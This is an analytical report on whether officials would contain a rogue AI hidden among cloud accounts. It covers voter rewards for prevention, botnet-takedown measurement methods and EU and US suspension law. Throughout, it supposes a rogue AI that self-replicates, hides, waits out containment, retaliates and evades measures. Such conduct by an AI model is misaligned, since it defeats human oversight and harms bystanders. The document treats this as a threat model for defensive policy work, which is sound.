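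The participants in these experiments were students, passers-by and online volunteers, who did not have to defend their choices in public. Some evidence closer to government comes from the Netherlands, which delays paying for very expensive new treatments while officials assess their value and negotiate the price. Like containment, this policy protects a large public but leaves identifiable patients worse off.

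Bomhof, Smids and colleagues (2024), in *Ethics of access to newly approved expensive medical treatments*, held three discussions about access to these treatments in early 2023. Each brought together seven or eight people for about four hours, including a doctor, an insurer, a patient representative and a policymaker. When someone described a particular cancer patient, real or fictitious, some of the others changed their position. One participant who had opposed letting patients pay for a treatment themselves found it acceptable for a four-year-old girl with cancer, and his own reaction puzzled him. Ethicists call this impulse the rule of rescue. People feel bound to save an identifiable person in mortal danger even when the same money would do more good elsewhere.

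These discussions had no control group, so it is impossible to separate the effect of considering a concrete patient from the effect of hours of argument. The girl's age was also a separate reason to favour her, because she had most of her life ahead of her. The participants mostly continued to oppose private payment as a general policy, but were drawn towards exceptions. Exceptions could still seriously damage the containment of a rogue AI. If its copies are hiding among the suspended accounts, each account that an official restores out of sympathy may release one.

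### An experiment on containment itself

A direct test would ask officials to impose a loss on one group to protect another. Participants should be people at ministries, regulators and cloud companies who might make such decisions, with a sample of ordinary citizens for comparison. They would be told that a rogue AI is hiding among 100,000 accounts, and given the cost of containment, the probability and size of the harm, and the share of that harm that suspending the accounts would avert. Giving everyone these numbers makes it less likely that those who refuse do so only because they think the danger is smaller.

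The researchers would randomly vary whether the scenario presents the account holders as a total or as a few people with names and stories. They would separately vary whether it presents the people at risk as a statistic or as residents of a named town that the AI has already attacked. Across scenarios, the expected averted harm would range from one to ten times the containment cost. The multiple at which half of the officials choose suspension estimates a/b. This multiple might be above 1 even without names, for fair reasons such as hardship, so the test is whether naming the account holders raises it and naming the people at risk lowers it.

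Half of the participants should start with the accounts running, and the other half with an automatic cut-off already in force that they can lift. Officials who fear blame for acting would tend to leave things as they are in both cases, while those moved by visible losses would favour the account holders, either by leaving the accounts running or by lifting the cut-off.

An experiment would need about 390 people for each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 50% to 60%. Few countries could spare that many suitable officials, so each official would have to judge several scenarios. Publishing the plan in advance, and the result whatever it is, would guard against the bias that distorted the charity research.

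Officials might answer differently when nothing is at stake, so a companion experiment could adapt Small and Loewenstein's game to losses of real money. A participant decides whether to take $2 from each of ten players, $20 in total. If she refuses, there is a one-in-ten chance that 100 other players lose $6 each, an expected loss of $60. In one version, the experimenter draws the ten players' numbers before the participant decides, and in the other, afterwards. If she is less willing to take the money once the numbers are known, the cause can't be a sad story or a child's face, because she knows the players only by number.

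## Do voters and officials reward prevention

An elected official who pays for prevention may be risking her job. If voters reward governments for repairing damage but don't notice damage that was prevented, she has little to gain from containing a rogue AI early. The best-known evidence comes from American floods, storms and earthquakes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched election results with federal spending and disaster damage in the roughly 3,100 US counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

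### Votes for relief but not for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra defined relief as spending after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness as spending beforehand, such as flood control and hurricane planning. They added up each county's spending per person over the three years before an election and tested whether the president's party gained votes where spending rose. They compared each county with itself over time, so lasting differences between places such as Florida and Nebraska could not produce the result. They also adjusted for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous vote.

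Increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. The estimate was slightly negative, and its margin of error rules out a gain even a sixth as large as the one from relief. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

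Disaster preparedness was still good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. Levees last for years, and including the savings in later cycles, adjusted for interest and wear, raised the estimate to about $15. Statistical error alone gives the $7.37 a range of about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The $7.37 is also an average, so the next project might save less per dollar than the urgent ones already built.

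The data only partly support the explanation that voters fail to reward preparedness because they cannot see what it achieves. Voters ignored large projects as much as small ones. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. Relief for shared purposes, such as clearing debris, won no votes, even though everyone in town can see a cleared street. Private benefit therefore seems to matter more here than visibility, and a government might win more votes by compensating people whose accounts were suspended than by suspending a rogue AI's accounts. Whether voters would also reward preparedness paid to individuals is unknown, because only 0.4% of it took that form.

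Later research suggests that voters reward disaster relief less reliably than it first seemed. *The Electoral Consequences of Natural Disasters* (2025) finds that mayors gain from a disaster only if it is very recent, and gain nothing from one that happens six or nine months before the vote. Herbert Hoover ran the relief effort after the great Mississippi flood of 1927, yet the flood reduced his vote share in the affected counties by 10.8 percentage points a year later. The finding that voters don't reward prevention has held up better. French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020 got no credit for hazard-prevention plans, even though the plans reduced the damage disasters did to local budgets.

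Prevention may still help a government indirectly, by sparing it blame for damage even if voters don't thank it for the prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2010), in *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting*, found that voters punish the president's party for economic damage from tornadoes. But their 2009 data give this idea little support, since damage had no clear effect on votes.

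### What voters want and what officials think they want

Voters may fail to reward prevention because they dislike it or because they never hear about it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue for the second explanation in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also preferred prevention.

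They then described a governor seeking re-election who had either increased taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or relief, or declined to do so. Raising prevention spending improved the governor's support 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending did. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 for relief.

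This result is compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. Survey respondents were told exactly what the governor had done, but real voters rarely know that, because journalists cover floods more than levees. It is also easy to approve of a hypothetical tax. Still, there is some evidence from real ballots that voters support prevention. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of legislative referendums on all subjects. That difference means little with only 11 cases, and some of the votes followed a disaster, but an electorate hostile to prevention would have rejected more of them.

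California's 2006 vote on flood control shows that voters can strongly support prevention, though it may take a disaster to persuade them. In January 2005, experts called the levees in the state's Central Valley a ticking time bomb. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the following year 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. In Los Angeles, which most of the money would not directly help, 67% voted for it. In New Orleans, attention faded quickly. In late 2006, 30% of residents named flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding, but by mid-2008 only 2% named them as their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, though hardly different enough to explain the whole fall.

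People respond less to information about averted harm than to a catastrophe. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. On average, respondents gave preparedness $44 million. Those who first read that more preparedness could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave it only about $5 million more. Personal experience of disasters made no clear difference. Even without the Katrina information, respondents gave preparedness a far larger share than the federal government did, so public opinion alone can't explain why the government spent so little.

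Officials may underestimate how much voters value prevention. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. If officials make the same mistake about rogue AI, they could respond too weakly even though most voters would support containment.

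Officials' recent record is mixed. In 2025 President Trump agreed to help 16 Virginia counties rebuild but refused the state's request for money to limit future damage. According to Scientific American's *Trump Quietly Halts Money to States for Preventing Disaster Damage*, no president had done this for at least 27 years. The refusal fits the pessimistic argument, but the routine approvals before it do not. Rumbach writes in *hazard mitigation is back baby* that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, spent about $2 billion a year on limiting future damage from 2015 to 2024. That spending fell sharply in 2025 and has since shown signs of recovery.

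Voters can also have a good reason to refuse prevention. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023), in *Who Do You Trust?*, had people play a game in which citizens could pay to prevent a disaster, but only the leader knew the price. Citizens paid less when the leader could profit from exaggerating the price. Voters might be similarly suspicious, perhaps with good reason, of an AI company that called for a rival's service to be shut down.

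### When nobody learns whether the danger was real

Invisible benefits can also lead to too much prevention. Fishman and Klunover (2020), in *To Act or not to Act?*, present a model of a leader who wants only to be re-elected. She loses if she does nothing and disaster strikes. She also loses if she acts and it then emerges that there was no danger. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and y the probability that, once she has acted, nobody ever finds out. Doing nothing costs her the election with probability p, and acting costs her the election with probability (1 − p)(1 − y). She therefore acts if

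p > (1 − y)/(2 − y).

If the truth always comes out, she acts only if disaster is more likely than not. If it comes out half the time, she acts once p passes one third, and if it never comes out, she acts against almost any danger. In the example of the 100,000 cloud accounts, where p was 2%, she would order the suspension only if the truth had at least about a 98% chance of staying hidden.

The model assumes that voters who can't tell whether the danger was real give the leader the benefit of the doubt. If they instead conclude from the lack of a disaster that there was no danger (the preparedness paradox), acting is much riskier for her than the formula implies.

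The year-2000 computer repair is the standard example of that paradox. Many older programs stored a year as two digits, so software that calculated pensions or loan interest would treat 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments worked for years to find and correct the code. The consultancy Gartner roughly estimated the worldwide cost at $300–600 billion, and the US Commerce Department roughly estimated the American share at $100 billion. Some of the money bought new computers that firms would have wanted anyway.

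When the date arrived, little went wrong. The US military could not use data from some spy satellites for several hours, and monitoring equipment failed at a Japanese nuclear plant without endangering anyone. In one of the more serious errors, which went unnoticed for months, a computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

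Many people concluded that the alarm had been a waste of money. Sceptics pointed to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which had done less or started later and also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the work had been unnecessary, and that organisations could often have waited and fixed systems as they failed. Defenders of the repairs replied that these countries depended less on old custom-written software and benefited from corrections American suppliers had already made to products sold worldwide. The point about custom-written software works better for Russia than for South Korea.

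Neither side could prove its case, because nobody had left a random sample of comparable systems unrepaired. Programmers who set clocks forward in tests found real faults, but nobody could tell from a test how far a failure would have spread or how quickly staff would have fixed it. The repairs were probably worth far more in a bank's central ledger than on an ordinary office computer.

Whichever side was right, the episode is some evidence against the pessimistic argument, because organisations spent hundreds of billions of dollars before the danger had produced a famous victim. But a fixed deadline made delay hard to defend, and a company that neglected its systems would itself suffer the failures and perhaps face lawsuits. A cloud company that unknowingly hosts a rogue AI has no such deadline, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

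### Prevention that kept its support

The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals kept its support for decades even though it imposed costs on identifiable companies. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone, and the United States banned most sprays containing them in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and satellite images let the public see it. Governments agreed to international limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had firmly established what caused the hole.

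Substitutes also made the phase-out much easier. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits and could sell the replacements. The treaty's members met regularly and tightened the schedule, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the transition. Scientists could measure the decline of the gases being phased out, which gave supporters better evidence of progress than the absence of a disaster.

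Crashes have sustained support for aviation safety even as flying has become safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT estimated that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Each crash has named victims, and permanent agencies investigate it and can order changes. The precautions also protect the same passengers who pay for them through their fares.

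Even a standing agency can wait too long to act. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the model keep flying, although its own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other regulators had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. When a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. Visible danger can also lead officials to overreact. Healy and Malhotra suggest that the US may have focused too much on airline security after the attacks of September 2001.

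Ozone and aviation are both successes, so they can't show which of their features were necessary for success. They suggest, though, that some containment measures would be easier to sustain than others. Customers who lose one AI model can often switch to another, much as manufacturers switched chemicals, but a hospital has no cheap substitute for its network. No agency has the authority to disable every copy of a rogue AI the way the FAA can ground every American aircraft of one type.

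### Decisions in hours, against an opponent

Healy and Malhotra's data can't show how an official would behave during a rogue AI incident. The data cover votes every four years and spending over three years, but an official might have to choose within hours, long before any voter could react. Flood planners can also use decades of records to estimate what a levee will save, and no such records exist for rogue AI.

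Unlike a hurricane, a rogue AI could change its behaviour in response to containment, for instance by staying quiet until officials restore the suspended accounts. Past damage would then be a poor guide to how much harm containment prevented.

The grounding of American aircraft on 11 September 2001 is a closer comparison, because officials faced a human enemy and had almost no time. About an hour after the first aircraft hit the World Trade Center, the FAA ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land, and some 4,500 did. An agency with the authority can evidently impose enormous costs on bystanders very quickly, but the FAA did so after millions of people had watched the attack on television.

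## Measuring the harm that botnet takedowns avert

Criminals use botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one controller, to send spam, steal passwords and flood websites with traffic until they fail. Researchers have counted spam, attacks and infected machines before and after several takedowns. These counts are the closest thing to a measurement of the harm that containing a rogue AI might avert.

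Unlike a rogue AI population, most botnets depend on a few control servers, which give defenders an obvious target, and botnets have human owners who can rebuild them from outside. Botnet takedowns also hurt few people besides criminals and their customers, so they are better evidence about averted harm than about whether officials will impose losses on bystanders.

### Before and after a disconnection

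The simplest method is to compare the amount of harm before and after a takedown. This assumes that nothing else would have changed that amount in the meantime.

On 11 November 2008, two network companies disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose customers included the controllers of several major botnets. Complaints about McColo had achieved little until the Washington Post showed the two companies the results of its investigation. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined seven weeks of email arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam dropped as soon as McColo went offline, while the volume of ordinary email hardly changed. The drop was so sudden that few other causes are plausible.

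The size of the drop depended on where people measured it. Google (2009) reported a 70% fall across its email security service, and Spamhaus, which publishes lists of known spam sources, saw about 60%. Spamhaus explained that people who counted only the messages that got past its lists would have seen less change, because the lists already stopped most botnet spam. Much of the averted spam would never have reached anybody's inbox. At Clayton's provider, for example, one filter that rejected messages to non-existent addresses stopped as many as 900,000 on some days before the drop and about 50,000 afterwards.

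According to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009), spam was back at its old level by the second half of March, four months after the disconnection. The disconnection may still have been having an effect then. If spam would otherwise have grown by a third over those months, the March level was a quarter lower than it would have been. Spam had grown quickly in early 2008 and then levelled off, so it is hard to know how much it would have grown without the disconnection.

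Later disconnections reduced spam for less time than McColo's did. According to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010), spam recovered in under a month after the closure of the provider 3FN and in two days after the closure of Real Host. Google suspected that spammers had built sturdier botnets after McColo. A before-and-after comparison from the first takedown would therefore have poorly predicted the effect of the next one.

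### Modelling the trend

An interrupted time series allows for growth and seasons. The analyst fits a curve to the counts and estimates how far they fell below it after the intervention. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, applied the method to "booters", websites that will flood a victim's connection with traffic for $10 to $20 a month. Many of the buyers want to knock opponents out of online games. In simplified form, the model is

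log(expected attacks in week t) = level + growth × t + season + effect × D,

where D is 1 in the weeks after a police action and 0 in other weeks. To count attacks, the researchers used decoy servers that posed as the badly configured machines that booters exploit.

In December 2018 the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 booter web addresses. Attacks fell to an estimated 32% below the number the model predicted, with a margin of error from 27% to 37%. The reduction lasted ten weeks.

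This method assumes that the earlier growth and seasonal pattern would have continued, and that nothing else reduced attacks at the same time. Collier and colleagues modelled an effect wherever attacks fell well below the curve, then found that these dips matched known police actions and court cases. Choosing the weeks this way, after seeing the data, can make an effect look larger and more certain than it was.

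In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp and colleagues (2019) studied the same FBI action using traffic records from internet providers and an exchange point. They found less traffic going to the machines that booters exploit, but no significant change in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of attacks. Collier and colleagues suggest that the study covered too few months to account for seasonal changes. If attacks normally rise at Christmas, a flat count in December could hide a real reduction.

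Christmas also complicates the most thorough evaluation so far. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied two international seizures, of 49 booter addresses in December 2022 and 13 in May 2023. They compared four independent counts of attacks and estimated the change at Christmas 2021, when there was no seizure. The table converts their estimates into percentages. Brackets mark changes that were not statistically significant.

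| Source of the count | Christmas 2021, no seizure | December 2022 seizure | May 2023 seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers | −37% | −39% | (+27%) |
| AmpPot decoy servers | (+24%) | −43% | (−33%) |
| Netscout, a security firm (attack types typical of booters) | −18% | −16% | (+3%) |
| Booters' own published totals | (−9%) | −13% | (0%) |

Two of the four attack counts fell about as much over an ordinary Christmas as they did after the December 2022 seizure. Vu and colleagues still think the seizure probably reduced attacks, because all four counts fell significantly that time, but they treat the estimates as an upper bound. Attacks recovered within about six weeks.

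The sites themselves recovered faster. Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned under new addresses, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned. The new addresses got 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones, yet the number of attacks recovered, so customers had probably found other sellers or other methods. The data end in 2023, before the seizure of 27 more booters in December 2024.

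### Comparing places

A comparison group is a similar place where nobody intervened. The method assumes that the two places would have followed parallel paths without the intervention, and that intervening in one did not affect the other.

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, scaling both counts to start at 100 in June 2016. During 2017 the trend lines had slopes of 3.2 for Britain and 5.3 for the United States. While the advertisements ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1.

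If attacks in Britain had followed the American trend, they would have kept growing, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have missed most of the benefit. Only one of the two countries had the advertisements, so some other event in Britain could have caused the difference. But if the estimate is right, a campaign costing a few thousand pounds held attacks down for longer than the FBI's seizures did, without burdening bystanders. Vu and colleagues note that the effect disappeared soon after the campaign ended, and that similar advertisements in other European countries had mixed results.

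Comparing countries can also reveal harm that doesn't show up in a global total. When police closed Webstresser, a large booter, in April 2018, attacks worldwide fell by about 21% for three weeks. But attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, probably in revenge against the Dutch police who led the operation. A rogue AI that works against its controllers might also retaliate, and an estimate of averted harm would have to subtract any damage it caused.

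### Counting the machines that remain

Hijacked computers regularly contact their controller for instructions. If defenders take over the internet address the computers contact, they can redirect the traffic to their own server, called a sinkhole. The sinkhole cuts off the criminals and records each machine that connects.

Conficker, a worm that spread through Windows computers from November 2008, is a rare case in which a lapse in containment caused visible financial losses. The worm was designed to resist takedown. Each infected machine tried 250 new addresses a day, and the criminals behind the worm needed to register only one of them to regain control, so defenders had to block or register them all, every day. They mostly succeeded, but two small errors in March 2009 let the criminals update some of the machines to a version that generated 50,000 possible addresses a day. In April the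 criminals used these machines to sell fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought at $50 to $100 each.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed almost six years of the sinkhole's records. Sinkholes record internet addresses, and one computer may use several. A German household's address typically changed every day, while a Dutch one could stay the same for months, so a weekly count would have greatly exaggerated infections in Germany. The researchers instead counted the different addresses seen in an average hour. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off, but it can still measure the rate of decline if the proportion it misses stays roughly constant.

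Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, long after the criminals had abandoned them. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year, a rate at which removing 99% of them takes ten years. Countries with national programmes to help people clean their computers did no better than the rest (p = 0.54), although there were too few programmes to rule out a modest benefit.

Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers saw no reason to spend money on a botnet that was no longer attacking anyone. This fits the pessimistic argument about rogue AI, in which people stop paying for containment once the danger is out of sight. The providers' choice was not obviously wrong, since the infected machines did little harm while the sinkhole controlled them. But the machines were still vulnerable. About 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more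 serious botnet, also appeared in the Conficker records, or 6% when the records were compared day by day.

A sinkhole measures how many machines are infected, which is a poor guide to how much harm they do. It also can't show whether criminals have moved to another botnet. Both problems apply to Emotet, which infected computers through email attachments and sold access to other criminals, including ransomware gangs. In January 2021, Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* announced that authorities in eight countries had taken control of Emotet's servers. HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* describes how German police then used those servers to remove the software from infected computers on 25 April.

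Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, reported that apart from some leftovers in the first weeks, he saw no new Emotet emails for months after the takedown, until 15 November. The gang rebuilt its network with the help of TrickBot, another botnet, which the takedown had left alone. CenturyLink's *Emotet Redux* later reported about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries, still fewer than before the takedown. The police had removed nearly every copy, but the people who could make new ones were still free. A rogue AI population might have nobody like that behind it, in which case disabling every copy would be more likely to last. But if its model is available for anyone to download, somebody could release it again.

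### From fewer attacks to harm averted

Suppose a botnet launches 1,000 attacks a day, a takedown cuts this to 700, and the number then climbs steadily back to 1,000 over 70 days. The reduction starts at 300 attacks a day and shrinks to zero, so it averages 150. The takedown therefore averts 150 × 70 = 10,500 attacks.

The takedown cuts attacks by 30% on the first day but averts only about 3% of a normal year's 365,000 attacks. An announcement in the first week would make it look much more effective than the annual total would.

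If 40% of the missing attacks have moved to methods that the researchers don't count, the takedown has averted only 6,300 attacks. A count that covered every method would not need this adjustment, because it would already include the attacks that moved. After the FBI's action in 2018, Collier and colleagues' decoy servers recorded little growth in attacks, while the booters' own totals kept rising from March 2019. The researchers think booters were switching to attacks the decoys couldn't detect.

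The estimate depends as much on how many attacks would have happened without the takedown, which the daily counts cannot show. If half of the fall would have happened anyway because of Christmas, the estimate drops from 10,500 attacks averted to 5,250, or to 3,150 after allowing for the attacks that moved. If attacks would instead have grown steadily from 1,000 to 1,100 a day over the 70 days, the takedown averted 14,000 before that allowance.

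The studies of booters, McColo and Conficker measured changes in activity or infection, so a claim that a takedown saved money needs separate evidence. To estimate the saving, a police agency must multiply the number of averted attacks by the average loss per attack, which is often the harder of the two to measure. If a takedown averted 6,300 attacks and the average loss was $100, it saved $630,000. But an agency that takes its average from victims who reported a crime might use $1,000 and claim $6.3 million, because people are more likely to report a serious loss than a game that froze for five minutes. Agencies also have an interest in making their operations look worthwhile.

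### DNSChanger and the delayed cut-off

In the DNSChanger case, officials could see who would suffer from a takedown. The malware changed computers' settings so that they looked up website addresses on the criminals' servers. Those servers sent users to fraudulent pages, and the criminals earned money from the clicks. In November 2011 the authorities prepared to arrest the gang and seize its servers, but infected computers could no longer find websites without them. Switching the servers off quickly might have disconnected some four million people, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Will You Lose Your Internet Connection on the 9th of July?*

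The FBI obtained a court order to replace the criminals' servers with clean ones. US-CERT's alert *DNSChanger Malware* (2012) warned that the order would expire on 8 March 2012 and that machines still infected might then lose their connection. The government asked for more time in a request, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2012), in which one internet provider estimated that about 50,000 of its customers were infected. The Hacker News' *FBI get 4 more months to fight with DNSChanger* (2012) reported that the clean servers were handling an average of 430,000 infected addresses, and that 94 of the 500 largest American companies still had infected machines. On 5 March the court extended the deadline to 9 July.

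The delay left victims exposed to other infections for as long as they didn't notice the problem, because DNSChanger could disable antivirus software. A commenter on Krebs on Security's *Court: 4 More Months for DNSChanger-Infected PCs* (2012) made this objection at the time. Keeping people online also removed the most obvious sign that their computers needed attention. In June, The Register (2012) put the number still affected at about 360,000, so three months of the extension had apparently helped only a minority.

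The authorities switched the servers off on 9 July as planned. Roughly 210,000 addresses were still using them at the final counts, but the shutdown caused no widespread disruption, partly because several internet providers had arranged to keep their own infected customers connected. As with the year-2000 repairs, the lack of disruption doesn't show that the precautions were unnecessary. If the authorities had switched the servers off in November, far more people would have lost their connections.

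DNSChanger is mild evidence against the idea that visible costs lead to weak action. Officials gave great weight to the people they might disconnect, but they still stopped the fraud immediately and delayed only the part of the operation that would hurt bystanders. They reduced the loss in advance, so there was little need to pay affected users afterwards. The same approach could work for a rogue AI that provides a useful service, if the authorities can move its customers to a legitimate model before disabling the AI. They would have to take control of the AI first, because DNSChanger's victims stayed safe from the fraud during the delay only because the FBI already controlled the servers.

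### What these methods could measure for rogue AI

If rogue AIs commit frequent, minor crimes, researchers could estimate the averted harm in much the same way. With thousands of break-ins or fraudulent emails a day as a baseline, they could measure how far the activity fell in the weeks after a mass suspension and how soon it recovered. A cloud company could suspend accounts in one region a few days before another and use the second region for comparison. This would fail if the AIs moved their work to the second region, because the suspension would then increase crime there.

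Copies of a rogue AI would be harder to count than infected machines. A sinkhole works because infected machines all contact an address that defenders can take over, and independent AI agents might have no such address. A rogue AI could also recover much faster than booters, which took up to ten weeks to regain their volume, or Emotet, which was gone for most of a year. An AI that copies itself in an hour might return before researchers had a week of data.

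In the rule for when to contain, r is the share of harm that containment averts. Such studies would help to estimate r for ordinary crime, but they would reveal little about p and H, the probability and size of a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year, ten years would most likely pass without one. Ten quiet years would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 26%, and ruling out 2% would take about 148 quiet years. By then the AI systems, their defences and the world's dependence on both would have changed too much for the early years to serve as a baseline.

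Researchers could count less serious events instead, such as escapes that engineers stopped within an hour. These would be frequent enough to analyse, and a fall in their number after a new precaution would be encouraging. But researchers would still have to assume how many stopped escapes correspond to one catastrophe, and they can't get that number from any botnet study. A measure that halves ordinary escapes also might not halve the risk of catastrophe, because the AIs most capable of causing one may also be the best at evading the measure.

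## Legal duties when accounts are suspended in large numbers

Suspending accounts is the mildest measure against a rogue AI, and one of the few that ordinary law already regulates in detail. European law mostly doesn't make a company hear every customer before cutting anyone off, a requirement that would delay containment. Its main duties begin when the account is closed, and the most demanding ones don't apply to the cloud companies whose computers a rogue AI would need.

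### What European providers owe a suspended customer

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), in the text issued by the Council of the European Union, gives companies different duties depending on what they do with their customers' information. Hosting services store it, and they include cloud and web hosting, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Online platforms, such as social networks, app stores and marketplaces, also show it to the public and have additional duties.

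| Duty | Cloud and web hosts | Online platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Publish clear terms and apply them proportionately (Article 14) | Yes | Yes |
| Give a statement of reasons (Article 17) | Yes | Yes |
| Run an internal complaints system (Article 20) | No | Yes, unless small |
| Take part in outside dispute settlement (Article 21) | No | Yes, unless small |
| Suspend repeat offenders after a warning (Article 23) | No | Yes, unless small |

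"Small" here roughly means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover.

The statement of reasons must give the facts behind the suspension, the rule that the customer broke, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. It is due no later than the day the suspension starts, so a company can suspend the account first and explain a few hours later. Article 17 requires reasons only as precise as "reasonably possible under the given circumstances", which probably lets a company keep some of its detection methods secret. A more detailed explanation could show a rogue AI how the company found it.

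Companies do not have to give a statement of reasons for acting against "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is roughly spam. This exception would cover a rogue AI that floods a marketplace with fake offers, but not one that quietly rents computers, or innocent customers whose accounts are suspended along with it.

A court might find that those customers have no right to reasons, because Article 17 applies when a company acts on the ground that a customer's information is illegal or breaks its terms. In the example of the 100,000 cloud accounts, the company suspends most holders only because it can't tell them apart from the AI, and nothing they stored broke any rule. A sensible company would still send them a notice, since the same one would do for everybody.

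Platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a suspension. If a complaint shows that the user's conduct did not justify the suspension, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Software can sort the complaints, but qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which can't be fully automated. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to a certified independent body for free or for a small fee. That body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases, and its decision does not bind the platform. Users can also go to court at any stage.

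Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning and a case-by-case assessment. It is better understood as a minimum duty to act against repeat offenders than as an obstacle to sudden mass suspensions, because Articles 17 and 20 also cover suspensions for breaking a company's own terms, and neither requires a warning. A customer could still argue under Article 14 that suspending 100,000 people to catch a few copies of an AI is disproportionate.

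The law is less settled for AI providers. A company that stores its customers' files and conversations looks like a hosting service, and one that publishes customers' chatbots for anyone to use looks like a platform. A company that only receives a question and returns an answer fits neither description well.

### American contracts and the Constitution

American law mostly leaves suspensions to the contract between company and customer. Amazon Web Services' standard agreement, for example, lets the company suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it decides that the customer's use poses a security risk. A customer who thinks the company broke the contract can sue, but such contracts usually limit damages, and a 1996 law, Section 230, has protected online services from many of these suits. Texas passed a law in 2021 that requires the largest social networks to explain removals and hear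 appeals, but it was not aimed at cloud hosting, and industry groups challenged it in court.

The constitutional right to due process binds only government, although people who lose an account sometimes complain that they were denied it. In 2020 a federal appeals court applied the same principle to free speech, holding that YouTube does not become a public body merely because almost everyone uses it.

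The Constitution applies if officials order the suspension. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case from 1976, judges weigh the person's interest, the government's interest, and the risk of a mistake, including how far more procedure would reduce it. A hearing usually comes first, except in emergencies. In 1908 the Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy food it judged rotten without first hearing the owner, who could sue afterwards. The case for acting first is stronger with a cloud account because the company can restore it, although a business that depends on the account might fail in the meantime.

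### How the European duties work at scale

Platforms filed 3.8 billion statements of reasons in the 180 days to early September 2026, about 21 million a day, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. They made 43% of the decisions entirely by machine. Most of the statements come from a few marketplaces removing product listings, so the total is a poor guide to the number of account suspensions. Google Shopping alone makes hundreds of millions of removals a month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database*, an independent tally of the same records. Neither source includes suspensions by cloud companies, because only platforms have to report.

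Counts of fake accounts give a better idea of how many suspensions a company can carry out. Meta acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. TikTok removed 148 million in the fourth quarter, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. At Facebook's fourth-quarter rate of about 12 million a day, a million suspensions take about two hours. Companies evidently don't hesitate to suspend accounts they believe are fake. A rogue AI hiding among paying customers is a harder case because most of the suspended accounts would belong to real people.

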